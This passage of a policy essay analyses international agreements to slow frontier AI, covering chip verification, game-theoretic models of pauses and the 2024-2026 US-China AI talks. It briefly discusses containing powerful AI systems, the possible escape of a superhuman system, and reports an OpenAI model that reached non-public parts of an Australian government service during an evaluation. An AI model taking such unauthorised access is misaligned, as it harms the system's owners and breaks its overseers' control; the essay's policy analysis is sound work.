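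Two facts make the position less hopeless. First, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers need far more compute to find out which are useful, and some of the most important improvements help mainly at large scale. Second, few people can do this work. Scher's rough estimate is tens of thousands worldwide, a group small enough to monitor. If governments criminalized the research, he would expect effort on it to fall to between 1% and 10% of its former level, though he calls this estimate speculative.

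He lists 28 ways to check or encourage compliance. He thinks whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work would be the most effective ways to detect secret projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial crimes between 10% and 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could offer similar rewards, along with asylum for the informant's family. Other measures have precedents in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets inspectors interview staff and visit any site at short notice, although no government has yet demanded such a visit.

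For known laboratories, Scher prefers automatic reviews of code and of what people ask AI models to do. He also proposes checking every large training run for unfamiliar methods. Someone cheating might discover a better algorithm on a few hidden chips, but would want a big cluster to exploit it. If inspectors watch all the big clusters, they can ask where the new method came from. This seems the most promising idea in the paper, because low-compute research has to become visible when it is used in a large training run.

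The check fails if the cheat also has a large hidden data centre, which Scher considers the hardest problem. The problem becomes harder once AI systems can do AI research themselves, because a secret project will then need only chips and a copy of a good enough model. Until then, it needs chips and rare experts, any of whom might defect.

That is a serious difficulty for Plan A, which would allow AI systems as capable as the best human researchers and rely on guards and slow data connections to contain them. The MIRI draft would stop before AI can automate AI research, which would make the problem easier. But the signatories of the July statement reported that the leading companies already think they could be close to that point, so a government that waits until 2029 may be too late to stop before it.

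### Hidden chips and open research

The AI Futures Project accepts that China or the United States might hide 1.5% of its chips. It calculates that a secret project of that size would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, which is one reason its plan ends around 2040 and not later.

If both countries hide the same percentage of their chips, the leader hides more computing power than the follower. Suppose the United States has the equivalent of 14 million H100s and China has two million. If each hides 1.5%, the United States has 210,000 secret chips and China has 30,000, fewer than half as many as at Huawei's site in Horinger. China would therefore need a more thorough search of American chips than the United States would need of Chinese ones, although American whistleblowers and journalists might make up some of the difference. Under the MIRI draft, even 30,000 hidden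 chips would be a grave breach, since they could complete a forbidden training run in under ten hours.

The estimate of more than a decade also depends on how quickly algorithms improve. In an online discussion of the AI Futures Project's plan, one critic argued that researchers might publish an algorithm so efficient that anyone could build a superintelligence on modest hardware, which would make counting chips pointless. The critic proposed making it a serious crime to spread advanced AI research, admitting only researchers with security clearances, and permanently stationing Chinese officials in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones.

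One good reply in the discussion was that Plan A tries to limit algorithmic progress and get most of its advances by adding compute, which a secret project would lack. Another was that if Chinese and American officials were stationed in each other's laboratories, both governments would learn of a dangerous algorithm, and each could run it in secret. Keeping the algorithm secret would keep it from terrorists and small countries but would not protect the two powers from each other.

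Open research solves the problem of theft by making the results available to everyone. But the leader can't take back what it publishes. If the agreement collapsed in 2034, China would keep all it had learned, and the United States would start the next race without its old lead. The halt proposed in the MIRI draft is safer for the leader in this respect, because little new knowledge would appear while it lasted.

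### Who would hold the power

The AI Futures Project fears a race partly because it might leave a tiny group, perhaps one person, in control of the only army of superintelligences. To prevent this, Plan A would spread capability among many companies and countries, so that any company that misbehaved would face others nearly as strong.

The inspectors would need great power, though. Scher's list includes monitoring software on researchers' computers, searches of their homes and files, lie detectors and sting operations. He acknowledges that governments could use such methods for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. The MIRI draft also says that it opens some paths to authoritarian rule, though fewer than the present course does. Both designs leave most decisions to Washington and Beijing, so countries such as India would live under rules made by the two states with the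 most to gain from keeping everyone else out.

Alexander's account of Plan A ends with a far more radical transfer of power. Around 2040, once people are very certain that the AI systems are aligned, governments give them the final say over nuclear weapons. A president would still run the country but could not launch missiles in an attempted coup. This would solve the commitment problem, because each government could bind its successors. It would also make a mistake about alignment impossible to correct, and people would have to base their certainty largely on research done by the AI systems they were examining.

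### The price of waiting

Slowing AI delays its benefits. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right, each year of unnecessary delay would lead to many deaths, and a halt lasting decades would lead to far more than the slowdown of a year or two that he has in mind.

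Alexander replies that Plan A would be slow only compared with an intelligence explosion. In the scenario, economies at least double in some years and AI helps to cure cancer by 2035, sooner than many opponents of a slowdown expect even without one. Most of the benefits would arrive on time if the AI systems permitted under the plan can do all this. If they can't, waiting delays more of the benefits, but anything dangerous would also take longer to appear.

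That reply does not help the MIRI draft, which would forbid the models in question. The case for the draft has to rest on the size of the danger. The draft would give up decades of progress to avoid a 10% chance of extinction. That trade looks much worse to someone who puts the chance at 0.1%, or who thinks two more years of alignment research would remove most of the danger. Alexander also points out that nuclear war and engineered pandemics would remain possible during a long delay, while the world waited for AI that might help prevent them. Members of the AI Futures Project still take a longer halt seriously. They call it Plan S, and one of them wrote that it might even be better than Plan A.

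### Would either government agree?

Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept an agreement that puts it permanently in second place, and that the United States should threaten to throttle Chinese AI to get a mutual deal. If he is right about China, Amodei's combination of pacing and export controls is a poor offer by itself. The AI Futures Project's proposal does give China a reason to sign, because a country that is losing a race should welcome an enforced tie.

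The leader may be less pleased. The pause game of Roussel and colleagues gives a rough idea of the terms both might accept. In the example with a capability gap of 0.1 and a catastrophe penalty of 2, racing alone was worth 0.34 to the follower and 0.51 to the leader. A deal would therefore have to give the follower more than a 34% chance of winning, up from 27%, and leave the leader more than 51%.

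| Follower's chance of winning under the deal | Follower | Leader |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 27% (the gap stays as it is) | Races | Pauses |
| 40% (the gap narrows) | Pauses | Pauses |
| 50% (a tie) | Pauses | Races, by a small margin |

With these numbers, the best offer nearly closes the gap. The leader would narrowly reject a tie, but would accept one if the loss from a catastrophe were 2.06 instead of 2. Once the follower has drawn level, neither side gains by racing alone, since that is worth 0.45 and pausing is worth 0.5. The danger comes earlier, when the leader has promised to share its lead but hasn't yet done so. The figures are only illustrative, since real governments can't estimate their chances this precisely. But they suggest that Amodei's offer favours the leader too much and that Plan A favours the follower slightly too much.

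Few people expect either government to sign soon. In an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A, gave the plan a 5% to 20% chance of adoption and saw a 15% risk of catastrophe even if governments adopted it. Chinese and Western researchers have begun to work together on the practical questions. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026) examines how far the two countries could cooperate on checking shared safety commitments.

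The nuclear analyst Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, recommends doing the technical work now, however unlikely an agreement seems, and proposes an exchange between verification experts. This costs little and would be useful for any of the designs. A president who became convinced of the danger next year could order a data centre to admit inspectors within days, but developing the monitoring equipment could take years.

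## How long a slowdown between unequal powers could hold

Even a pause that inspectors can verify may become harder to keep over time, because both countries would probably keep adding chips while their AI models stayed the same. In 2026 economists began to model how long restraint between AI rivals could last. They chose many of their numbers for illustration, so their dates aren't forecasts, but their work shows what restraint depends on. In one economic model, a pause lasts longer when the follower has much less compute than the leader.

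### When both sides would rather slow down

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, imagine two AI companies that can each develop at any speed from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than a company at full speed. There is no danger while the more advanced company stays within what safety research can handle. If it goes further, both companies face a risk of disaster that would end their profits for good. Until a disaster happens, each company's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's.

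In one example, a company's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, and safety research advances at half of full speed. If both companies race, their profits grow at a rate of 2 − 1 = 1. If both stay level with safety research, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, profits grow at half that rate, or 0.5. Racing therefore adds 0.5 to the growth rate, and the companies weigh this against the hazard, the rate at which a race would bring disaster.

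| Hazard | What is stable | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 0.5 | Racing only | The extra growth outweighs the danger, even for the two companies together |
| 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing | Both prefer pacing, but neither gains by slowing down alone |
| Above 1 | Pacing only | A leader gains by slowing down even if its rival races |

The upper limit is 1 because a leader's own progress brings growth of 2, and a leader that slows to half speed by itself loses half of that.

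At a hazard of 0.9, pacing is worth 0.40 to each company and racing 0.34, relative to its initial profits. A leader can't get the 0.40 by slowing down alone. If its rival races whatever happens, the leader gains a short period of safety but loses its lead, and ends up slightly worse off than if it had raced from the beginning. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) report in *Racing to Ruin* that two AI chief executives described much the same position that January. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined, and Amodei agreed, but said that such a deal would be very hard to enforce.

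In the pacing strategy, the leader waits at the limit of what safety research can handle until the follower, developing at full speed, catches up. The two then advance together. This works only if the leader has not already gone too far beyond that limit. If it has, it would lose too much by waiting for safety research to catch up, so it keeps racing.

Fudenberg and Koh model competition between companies, though they think the results might also apply to the United States and China. A government would lose far more than profits in a disaster, which should make pacing easier. But a company that falls behind in the model can always keep competing, so the model omits the irreversible loss a government fears when it expects its rival to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

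### When rivals can hide their progress

A company's best internal AI system may be months ahead of anything it has released. In an extension of the September model, each company sees its rival's progress only after a fixed delay, when the rival releases a system. A company that secretly speeds up has therefore built a lead by the time its rival notices. The rival can then speed up too, but it can't close the gap, because neither company can exceed full speed.

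Suppose the hazard in the example is 0.9 however far the companies go beyond the safety limit. Racing in secret is worth 0.34 if the rival notices at once, just under 0.40 if the rival takes half a unit of time to notice, and 0.41 if it takes a full unit. Pacing is worth 0.40, so it holds with the shorter delay but not the longer one. Whatever the delay, pacing is impossible if the hazard is below 0.5 and stable if it is above 1. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies could benefit from letting outside evaluators track their unreleased models, as Amodei has proposed.

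Quicker detection doesn't always help, though. In *Racing to Ruin*, a company that stops can never restart. If the companies are slow to learn of each other's stops, neither expects its own stop to persuade the other in time, and racing until disaster becomes self-enforcing. If they learn quickly, each would rather confirm that its rival has stopped before stopping itself. When the two have only moderate trust in each other's rationality, quicker detection can therefore make them less willing to stop immediately, and only much quicker detection restores their willingness. A treaty could reduce this problem by setting the same deadline for both sides, though each might still delay while it checked on the other.

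### How long a halted leader stays ahead

In November the Texas A&M University economist Li Gan applied this kind of reasoning to countries. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gives the follower two sources of progress. Its own research adds a fixed amount, a, each month. Spillover from the leader closes a fixed fraction, δ, of the capability gap each month. If the leader halts, the gap G therefore changes at the rate

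dG/dt = −(a + δG).

Starting from a gap of G₀, it shrinks along the path

G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ)e^(−δt) − a/δ.

The follower draws level when G reaches zero. Solving for that date gives the catch-up time

T* = ln(1 + u)/δ, where u = δG₀/a.

The number u compares spillover with the follower's own research at the moment of the halt.

Suppose the follower's research adds 1 point a month, the gap is 29.4 points, and spillover closes 13.2% of the gap each month. At first, spillover adds 3.9 points a month, so the follower advances by 4.9. If the follower was keeping pace with the leader until the halt, it is six months behind (29.4/4.9 = 6). But it will slow down as the gap closes, because less remains for it to learn from the leader.

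| Months after the leader halts | Gap | Monthly progress from spillover | Monthly progress from own research |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 29.4 | 3.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 17.3 | 2.3 | 1 |
| 6 | 9.2 | 1.2 | 1 |
| 9 | 3.7 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The formula gives the same answer, ln(4.9)/0.132, or about 12 months.

However, the model assumes the 12 months. Lifland and colleagues put the American lead at four to eight months and estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Gan chose the amount of spillover that makes those two estimates consistent. Spillover has to supply about 80% of the follower's progress if the lag is six months, 94% if it is four months, and 58% if it is eight. MIRI's estimate that a Chinese company might catch up in about six months would fit a six-month lag with no spillover. The choice between six and 12 months therefore depends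 on how much Chinese developers rely on American models and methods, which is disputed.

Gan's full model adds growing compute and AI systems that speed up AI research. It still starts with a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time, with 81% of the follower's initial progress coming from spillover.

### What a leader can do alone

A leader doesn't have to stop completely. In the example above, it will never fall behind if it advances by at least 1 point a month, which is the speed of the follower's own research and about a fifth of the leader's former pace. If it advances by 2 points a month, its lead settles at 7.6 points, but the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months to about five. The leader could then no longer halt for long without losing its lead.

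Gan also simulated the risk of catastrophe, using Lifland and colleagues' illustrative figure of 75% for a leader that develops at full speed. The risk is 80% if both countries race. It falls to 29% if the leader pauses alone for 12 months and spends the time on safety research, to 27% if both pause for 12 months, and to 7% if both pause for 24 months.

These reductions depend on Gan's assumption that the danger from both countries ends when either of them reaches AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, perhaps because that country can then defend itself and everyone else. If the follower's AI remains dangerous, the leader's 12-month pause leaves the risk at 94%, and a joint pause of 24 months leaves it at 79%. The risk stays this high partly because Gan assumes the follower's safety research advances at only half the leader's normal rate. If it advanced at the full rate, the leader's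 12-month pause would leave the risk at 62%.

The simulations also raise a problem for domestic regulation. Lifland and colleagues think the ideal rule would be a legal ceiling on each company's risk, because it would slow AI most when AI is most dangerous. In Gan's model, a monthly ceiling lowers the risk from the leader's own AI from 75% to 65%, but raises the total risk from 80% to 97% if the follower keeps racing, because the leader slows down just when models are becoming most powerful and the follower catches up. The total risk is 41% under a cruder rule, where the leader always uses 5% of its compute for making models more capable and 25% for safety research. Lifland and colleagues would relax their ceiling if China sped up, which might avoid the worst of the increase in risk but would also remove much of the restraint.

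A leader can also lengthen the catch-up time directly. Halving spillover, which Gan uses to represent better security against theft, adds 2.9 months. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter, which represents chip restrictions, adds 1.5 months. Those cuts differ in size, so they don't show which policy works better. In the simple formula, a 10% cut to either spillover or the follower's own research adds about 0.6 months. This suggests that a government that controls chips but doesn't protect its laboratories from theft is neglecting an equally useful measure.

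### The price of deterring a breakout

Gan next asks whether two countries would keep an agreement to pause. Each values survival at 1 and full control of the future at 4, and expects half of that control if both pause or both develop AI. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if only one does and 40% if neither does. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. If both pause, each country's payoff is therefore 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. The other payoffs are calculated the same way and listed with the leader's first.

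| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leader pauses | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| Leader advances | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring both countries race and get 1.0. With monitoring, a country that catches its rival cheating in time can restart its own programme, and it prefers to because racing is worth 1.0 and waiting only 0.6. The rival then gets 1.0 as well.

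The response window, w, sets how long the monitors have. If they would produce an average of m findings a month while a country was cheating, they miss the breakout throughout the window with probability e^(−mw). Cheating doesn't pay if

3.2e^(−mw) + 1.0(1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5.

The chance of missing the breakout must therefore be no more than 1.5/2.2, or 68%, which requires mw to be at least 0.383.

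Each country must also gain more from cooperation than it spends on monitoring. Gan assumes that a system producing one finding a month would cost each country 27. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will fund more than 1.5/27 = 0.056 findings a month, or about one every 18 months. With that much monitoring, the response window must be at least 0.383/(1.5/27) = 6.89 months to deter a breakout, which Gan calls the critical window. If the window is shorter, the monitoring needed costs more than the agreement is worth.

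This is a weak kind of security. With just enough monitoring to deter cheating, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Cutting that to 10% would take six times as much monitoring, which the two countries in this example could never afford. Real governments may not accept a treaty that relies so heavily on the other side correctly calculating that cheating isn't worth the risk.

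### Why the time runs out

In Gan's model, compute doubles every six months, even during a pause. Research speed rises with the square root of compute, so it doubles every year. A follower that starts to cheat after a year has the same gap to close as on the first day, but can do its own research twice as fast. It would catch up sooner, leaving the leader less time to respond.

| Month of the pause | Response window, in months | Value of cooperation after paying for monitoring |
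| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 |

The window passes 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, effective monitoring would leave each country with less than the 1.0 it could get from a race. Both countries' best models are still exactly as good as they were on the first day, so officials who watched only the capability gap would miss the danger.

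Lifland and colleagues worry that the same stockpile of chips, which they call "dry tinder", could produce a very fast race when an agreement ends. This was one reason their colleagues included a threat to destroy compute in Plan A.

How long the agreement can last depends heavily on its terms and on the cost of monitoring. In Gan's simulations of a 36-month joint pause, also committing both countries to the same amount of safety research, checked by inspectors, cuts the risk of catastrophe by 32%. Applied to the agreement game as an illustration, the same cut lowers the risk under cooperation from 10% to 6.8%. This makes cooperation more valuable and cheating less tempting, so the critical window falls to 5.44 months and the agreement can last until month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring instead reduces the critical window to 3.45 months and extends the agreement to month 31.8. By then,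 only about four months of the planned pause remain, too few for the follower to catch up before the leader restarts. If monitoring costs twice as much, the two countries can't sustain an agreement even on the first day.

A slow response also shortens the window. The last date falls from month 18.9 to month 14.8 if the leader needs one month to restart after discovering a breakout, and to month 10.9 if it needs two. This is a reason for caution about chips that enforce an agreement by refusing forbidden work. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that if one country secretly found a way around such restrictions, the other might need extra time to unlock its own chips. That country could resume at once if its chips only reported their activity.

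Tougher penalties would also help the agreement last longer. A country that cheats in Gan's game risks little, because the worst outcome is the race it would have had without an agreement. If being caught left it with a payoff of 0 instead of 1.0, the critical window would shrink to about 4.4 months by the same arithmetic, and the agreement could last until about month 30. This supports backing a pause with sanctions or a threat of sabotage, provided the other country would actually carry them out.

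The most direct remedy would be to stop adding chips. Without growth in compute, the follower's catch-up time would start at more than 12 months and stay there, so the window would never shrink. But China would be unlikely to accept a freeze that left it with about a seventh of America's compute, and neither country could expand the AI services it was still allowed to run.

A fixed end date might be easier to accept. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends a fixed first period, during which a new international organisation would work out when faster development would be safe. In extraordinary circumstances, a country could leave with four months' notice, about the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre. A short period also limits what a cheating follower can achieve. In Gan's model, the follower can't overtake during a pause shorter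 than its catch-up time, so the leader could risk a first pause of just under 12 months without monitoring. Each renewal would have to be shorter, since the catch-up time falls to 8.6 months after a year, and the leader would first need to check that the follower hadn't already cheated.

Short pauses help the follower less, because a leader that advances in secret is further ahead from the first day. Finke also points out that developers who expect an agreement to lapse could spend its last months preparing to speed up.

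### More equal rivals have less time

A follower that relies on its own research slows less as it approaches a halted leader. In the next cases, Gan keeps the lag at six months but gives the follower more research capacity and less spillover. The compute shares below follow from the model's square-root rule.

| Follower's compute, as a share of the leader's | Progress from spillover | Catch-up time at the start, in months | Last month the agreement can hold |
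| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About 2% | 81% | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| About 7% | 61% | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| About 18% | 41% | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| 50% | None | 6.0 | Never |
| 100% | None | 4.4 | Never |

A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader catches up in only 4.4 months, because the leader had fewer chips when it made the same progress. Deterring that follower takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. The two could still reach an agreement if monitoring cost half as much, since the critical window would then be 3.45 months.

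Gan's main example may overstate how much time the United States would have. The follower in that example does as much research of its own as 2% of the leader's compute would support, whereas China has 11% to 20% of America's compute. At a ratio of 7:1, or 14%, China would fall between the second and third rows if it used the same share of its chips for research as the United States. The agreement would then fail between month 2.5 and month 8. China's chips may be less productive than this ratio implies, and its laboratories may have less access to them, but 18.9 months looks optimistic in this respect.

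Two countries with equally good models have no response window in the original sense, because whichever cheats is ahead at once. How long an agreement can hold then depends on how large a lead would be decisive. If a lead of six months is enough, no agreement can hold. If the cheating country needs as much progress as a full-speed programme would make in its first 12 months, the agreement can last until month 12.4. If it needs 18 months' worth, the agreement can last until month 22.8. Plan A would bring the two countries level and then pause for five years, so it would need much cheaper monitoring than Gan assumes, or much stronger penalties.

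These results run against the common fear that inequality prevents agreement, though that fear has good grounds. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* reports that leading Chinese military strategists have described arms control as a struggle in which great powers protect their advantages. They also believe Soviet concessions in arms talks helped weaken the Soviet Union. In the pause game, too, the follower was harder to persuade than the leader.

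Both views can be right, because inequality affects an agreement in two ways. A follower with little compute needs longer to catch up, which makes cheating easier to answer. But a follower that expects to do badly in a race also expects less from an agreement that preserves the balance of power, so it has less to lose by cheating. Gan shows this by changing how much control each country expects. If each expects half, the agreement can last until month 18.9. If the leader expects 55%, it can last only until month 10.8, and at 60%, until month 2.9. If the follower expects 55%, it can last until month 25.7.

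Gan varies compute and expected control separately, although in practice a country with much more compute would surely expect to do better in a race. The model therefore can't show whether inequality is good or bad overall. It does suggest that the most durable agreement would leave the follower behind in capability but promise it at least half of the eventual benefits. The follower would then have to trust the leader to share those benefits later, when the leader might be too strong to be forced to.

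### How far to trust the dates

The shrinking window is the most robust part of Gan's result. It follows from assuming that both countries stop advancing their AI models, compute keeps growing, and more compute speeds up a secret project. In Gan's model, the window shrinks whatever values the two governments place on control or survival. The dates are much less certain because they depend on those values and on the price of monitoring, for which Gan had no real-world evidence.

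How long the agreement holds depends especially on the assumed risk of catastrophe. In the agreement game, a race carries a 40% risk, but in Gan's own simulations it carries 80%. If the governments believed the higher figure, a leader that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than start a race. Its threat to restart would therefore not be credible, and no amount of monitoring would deter the follower. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research, and the agreement then holds from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If a race carries only a 28% risk, cooperation is worth so little that the agreement fails within days.

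Another assumption is that the follower gains a great deal just by overtaking the leader's halted models. In the simulation, the follower can't stay ahead for long, because once it passes the leader it has nobody to learn from, and its own research runs at about an eighth of the leader's speed. Even if the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits the full 36 months before restarting, the leader is still first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists. If only the final winner matters, this follower therefore has little reason to cheat. Its breakout is dangerous only if it can use a temporary lead, for example to disable the leader's data centres.

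The leader might cheat too. Gan gives the follower a constant 12 months to respond, but growing compute should shorten that time as well. If a leader's breakout becomes decisive after the equivalent of 12 months at full speed, the agreement ends at month 12.4 instead of month 18.9, and China runs out of time first.

The monitors in this game never raise a false alarm, and monitoring costs only money. Coe and Vaynman found that inspections can also expose secrets that help a rival to attack, a risk Gan leaves out. If governments treated that risk as adding about three-quarters to the cost of monitoring, the agreement would be impossible from the first day.

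Racing remains an equilibrium of Gan's game even when every condition for cooperation holds. If each government expects the other to cheat as soon as they sign, both will cheat, however much they have spent on monitoring.

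## The US-China talks on AI, 2024 to 2026

The United States and China have agreed in writing that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. They have also agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other of incidents. They have not agreed to limit what either country builds. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, says the two presidents reached a further understanding on military AI in November 2026, but no written statement released after their meeting mentioned it.

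### Geneva and Lima

At a summit near San Francisco in November 2023, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to start government talks on AI (Xinhua, *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI*, 2023). Their officials met once, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to *Mechanism offers platform for China, US to contribute to global AI regulation* (Xu and Yang, 2024), both sides called the meeting "constructive". American officials said they had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, while Chinese officials said they had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry.

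Technology specialists from the National Security Council and the State Department led the US delegation, while the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led China's, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* links this difference to the two governments' aims. China treated the talks largely as a way to steady the whole relationship, as it had with climate talks, whereas the United States wanted a specialised channel for managing security risks.

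In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also said that both countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly, wording that Chinese state television repeated in October 2026. The nuclear promise was easy to make because neither government wanted a machine to make that decision, whichever of them had the better AI. But the promise still allowed an AI system to detect an apparent attack, choose targets and recommend a launch to a president with a few minutes to decide.

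The Geneva talks did not continue after the American administration changed in January 2025. Asia Society attributes this mainly to who staffed the talks. It called the Lima statement the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached.

### From Beijing to Washington

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Beijing in May 2026. The White House announced in its *Fact Sheet* (2026) that they wanted a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Two days later, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that the presidents had also agreed to talks on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without official talks.

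Asia Times (2026) reported that in July, Chinese state media and commentators said the Trump administration wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. They expected more American restrictions, which they thought would only make Chinese companies more self-sufficient.

The first talks took place in New York in September, a few days before Xi's visit to Washington. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led them as part of the eighth round of trade negotiations, according to CCTV's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. Both men have far more authority than the officials who met in Geneva, and they already meet often. But they also negotiate over tariffs and rare earths, so either government could hold up the AI talks to gain concessions on trade. The foreign ministry, which had led for China in 2024, no longer seems to be in charge. In October, when a reporter asked for the date and participants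 of the next round, its spokeswoman suggested asking the responsible department (Beijing Daily's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*).

On the morning of the Washington summit, 24 September, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that this was "China's position also". A few hours later, Xi stood beside him at the White House and said that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, points out that Trump's public statements did not match his government's diplomacy. Two days before the summit, Trump had told the United Nations that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, while Bessent was proposing a formal alert system to China.

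The two governments published the results on 25 and 26 September. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions.

| | White House | Chinese government |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
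| Channel | "for SI incidents" | "for AI incidents" |

The commitments are the same, and the main disagreement is over what to call AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports the White House's statement that the two sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence". The Chinese government, however, went on calling it AI. The American term is also so vague that an "SI incident" could be anything from a faulty chatbot to the escape of a system more capable than any human.

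*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) reported that the two governments also planned a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. The published passages on AI don't connect the memorandum to the incident channel, though soldiers may be the first to notice an AI incident that looks like an attack. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, but cited analysts who valued the new working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating.

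### What the incident channel would carry

During an internal training and evaluation exercise in June 2026, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). OpenAI said it had no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If the service had belonged to the Chinese government, officials in Beijing would have seen an American system breaking into a state network and would have had to guess whether anyone had ordered it to.

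Bessent described the new channel as a direct way for either government to notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models. Almost everything else about it is still undefined.

| Question | What officials have said | What is still open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What must a government report? | Serious incidents; the American proposal covered those related to national security | The threshold, and whether failed tests, near misses and military systems count |
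| How soon? | Swiftly | Any deadline |
| Who answers? | Bessent and He led the first talks | Who staffs the channel, and at what hours |
| What does an alert contain? | Nothing specific | Which technical details a government has to share |
| What happens next? | Nothing specific | Whether the other side may ask questions or expect help |
| What if a government stays silent? | Nothing specific | Whether there is any penalty |

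It is unclear whether the channel is operating yet. Kevin Rudd, the head of the Asia Society, told Chinese state television in early October that he understood it was already in operation, but in mid-November EconoTimes still described the two countries as establishing it.

Reporters have compared the channel to the "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow, which was actually a text link. The superpowers agreed to set up that link in June 1963, after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous, and put it into service that August. But Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the United States and China lack shared criteria for when an incident deserves a warning and a common understanding of how to respond, so a technical failure could look like an attack even with a fast connection.

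A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is a better model. Each country promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. Officials could recognise such an incident when it happened. An AI agreement would need an equally clear trigger, such as a model gaining unauthorised access to a computer system in the other country.

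A crisis call also helps only if the other side answers. The Pentagon said China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

An unreliable channel could do harm, because each government would start to treat the other's silence as evidence. Suppose an American AI system breaks into a Chinese network, and Chinese officials think it equally likely to be an accident or an attack. They expect Washington to send a warning after 80% of accidents and a false one after 20% of attacks. Their estimate of the probability of an attack would then fall from 50% to 20% if a warning arrived, and rise to 80% if none did.

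Now suppose that American companies are slow to tell their own government about accidents, so Washington actually warns of only 40% of them. Silence should then raise the probability of an attack to only 57%. Chinese officials who still expected a warning after 80% of accidents would badly overestimate the danger.

The channel would work much better if both governments required their companies to report incidents to them within hours or days, because a government can pass on only what it knows. OpenAI, for example, did not publicly apologise for the Australian intrusion until 28 September, about three months after it happened.

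Chinese commentators want firm rules as well. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to state television, proposes that the two countries first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They would then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen to a government that fails to report. The commentary argues that without reports there will be no record of past cases from which to learn how such risks develop. A Chinese source close to the negotiations said time had been short in September and the two sides had left the specifics to November.

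### Shenzhen and the missing round

According to the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent told an American audience on 10 November that he wanted the two sides to use the next round to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". He said that the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific summit of 18 and 19 November, would advance the dialogue. As of 17 November, the governments had not announced a separate date for the round.

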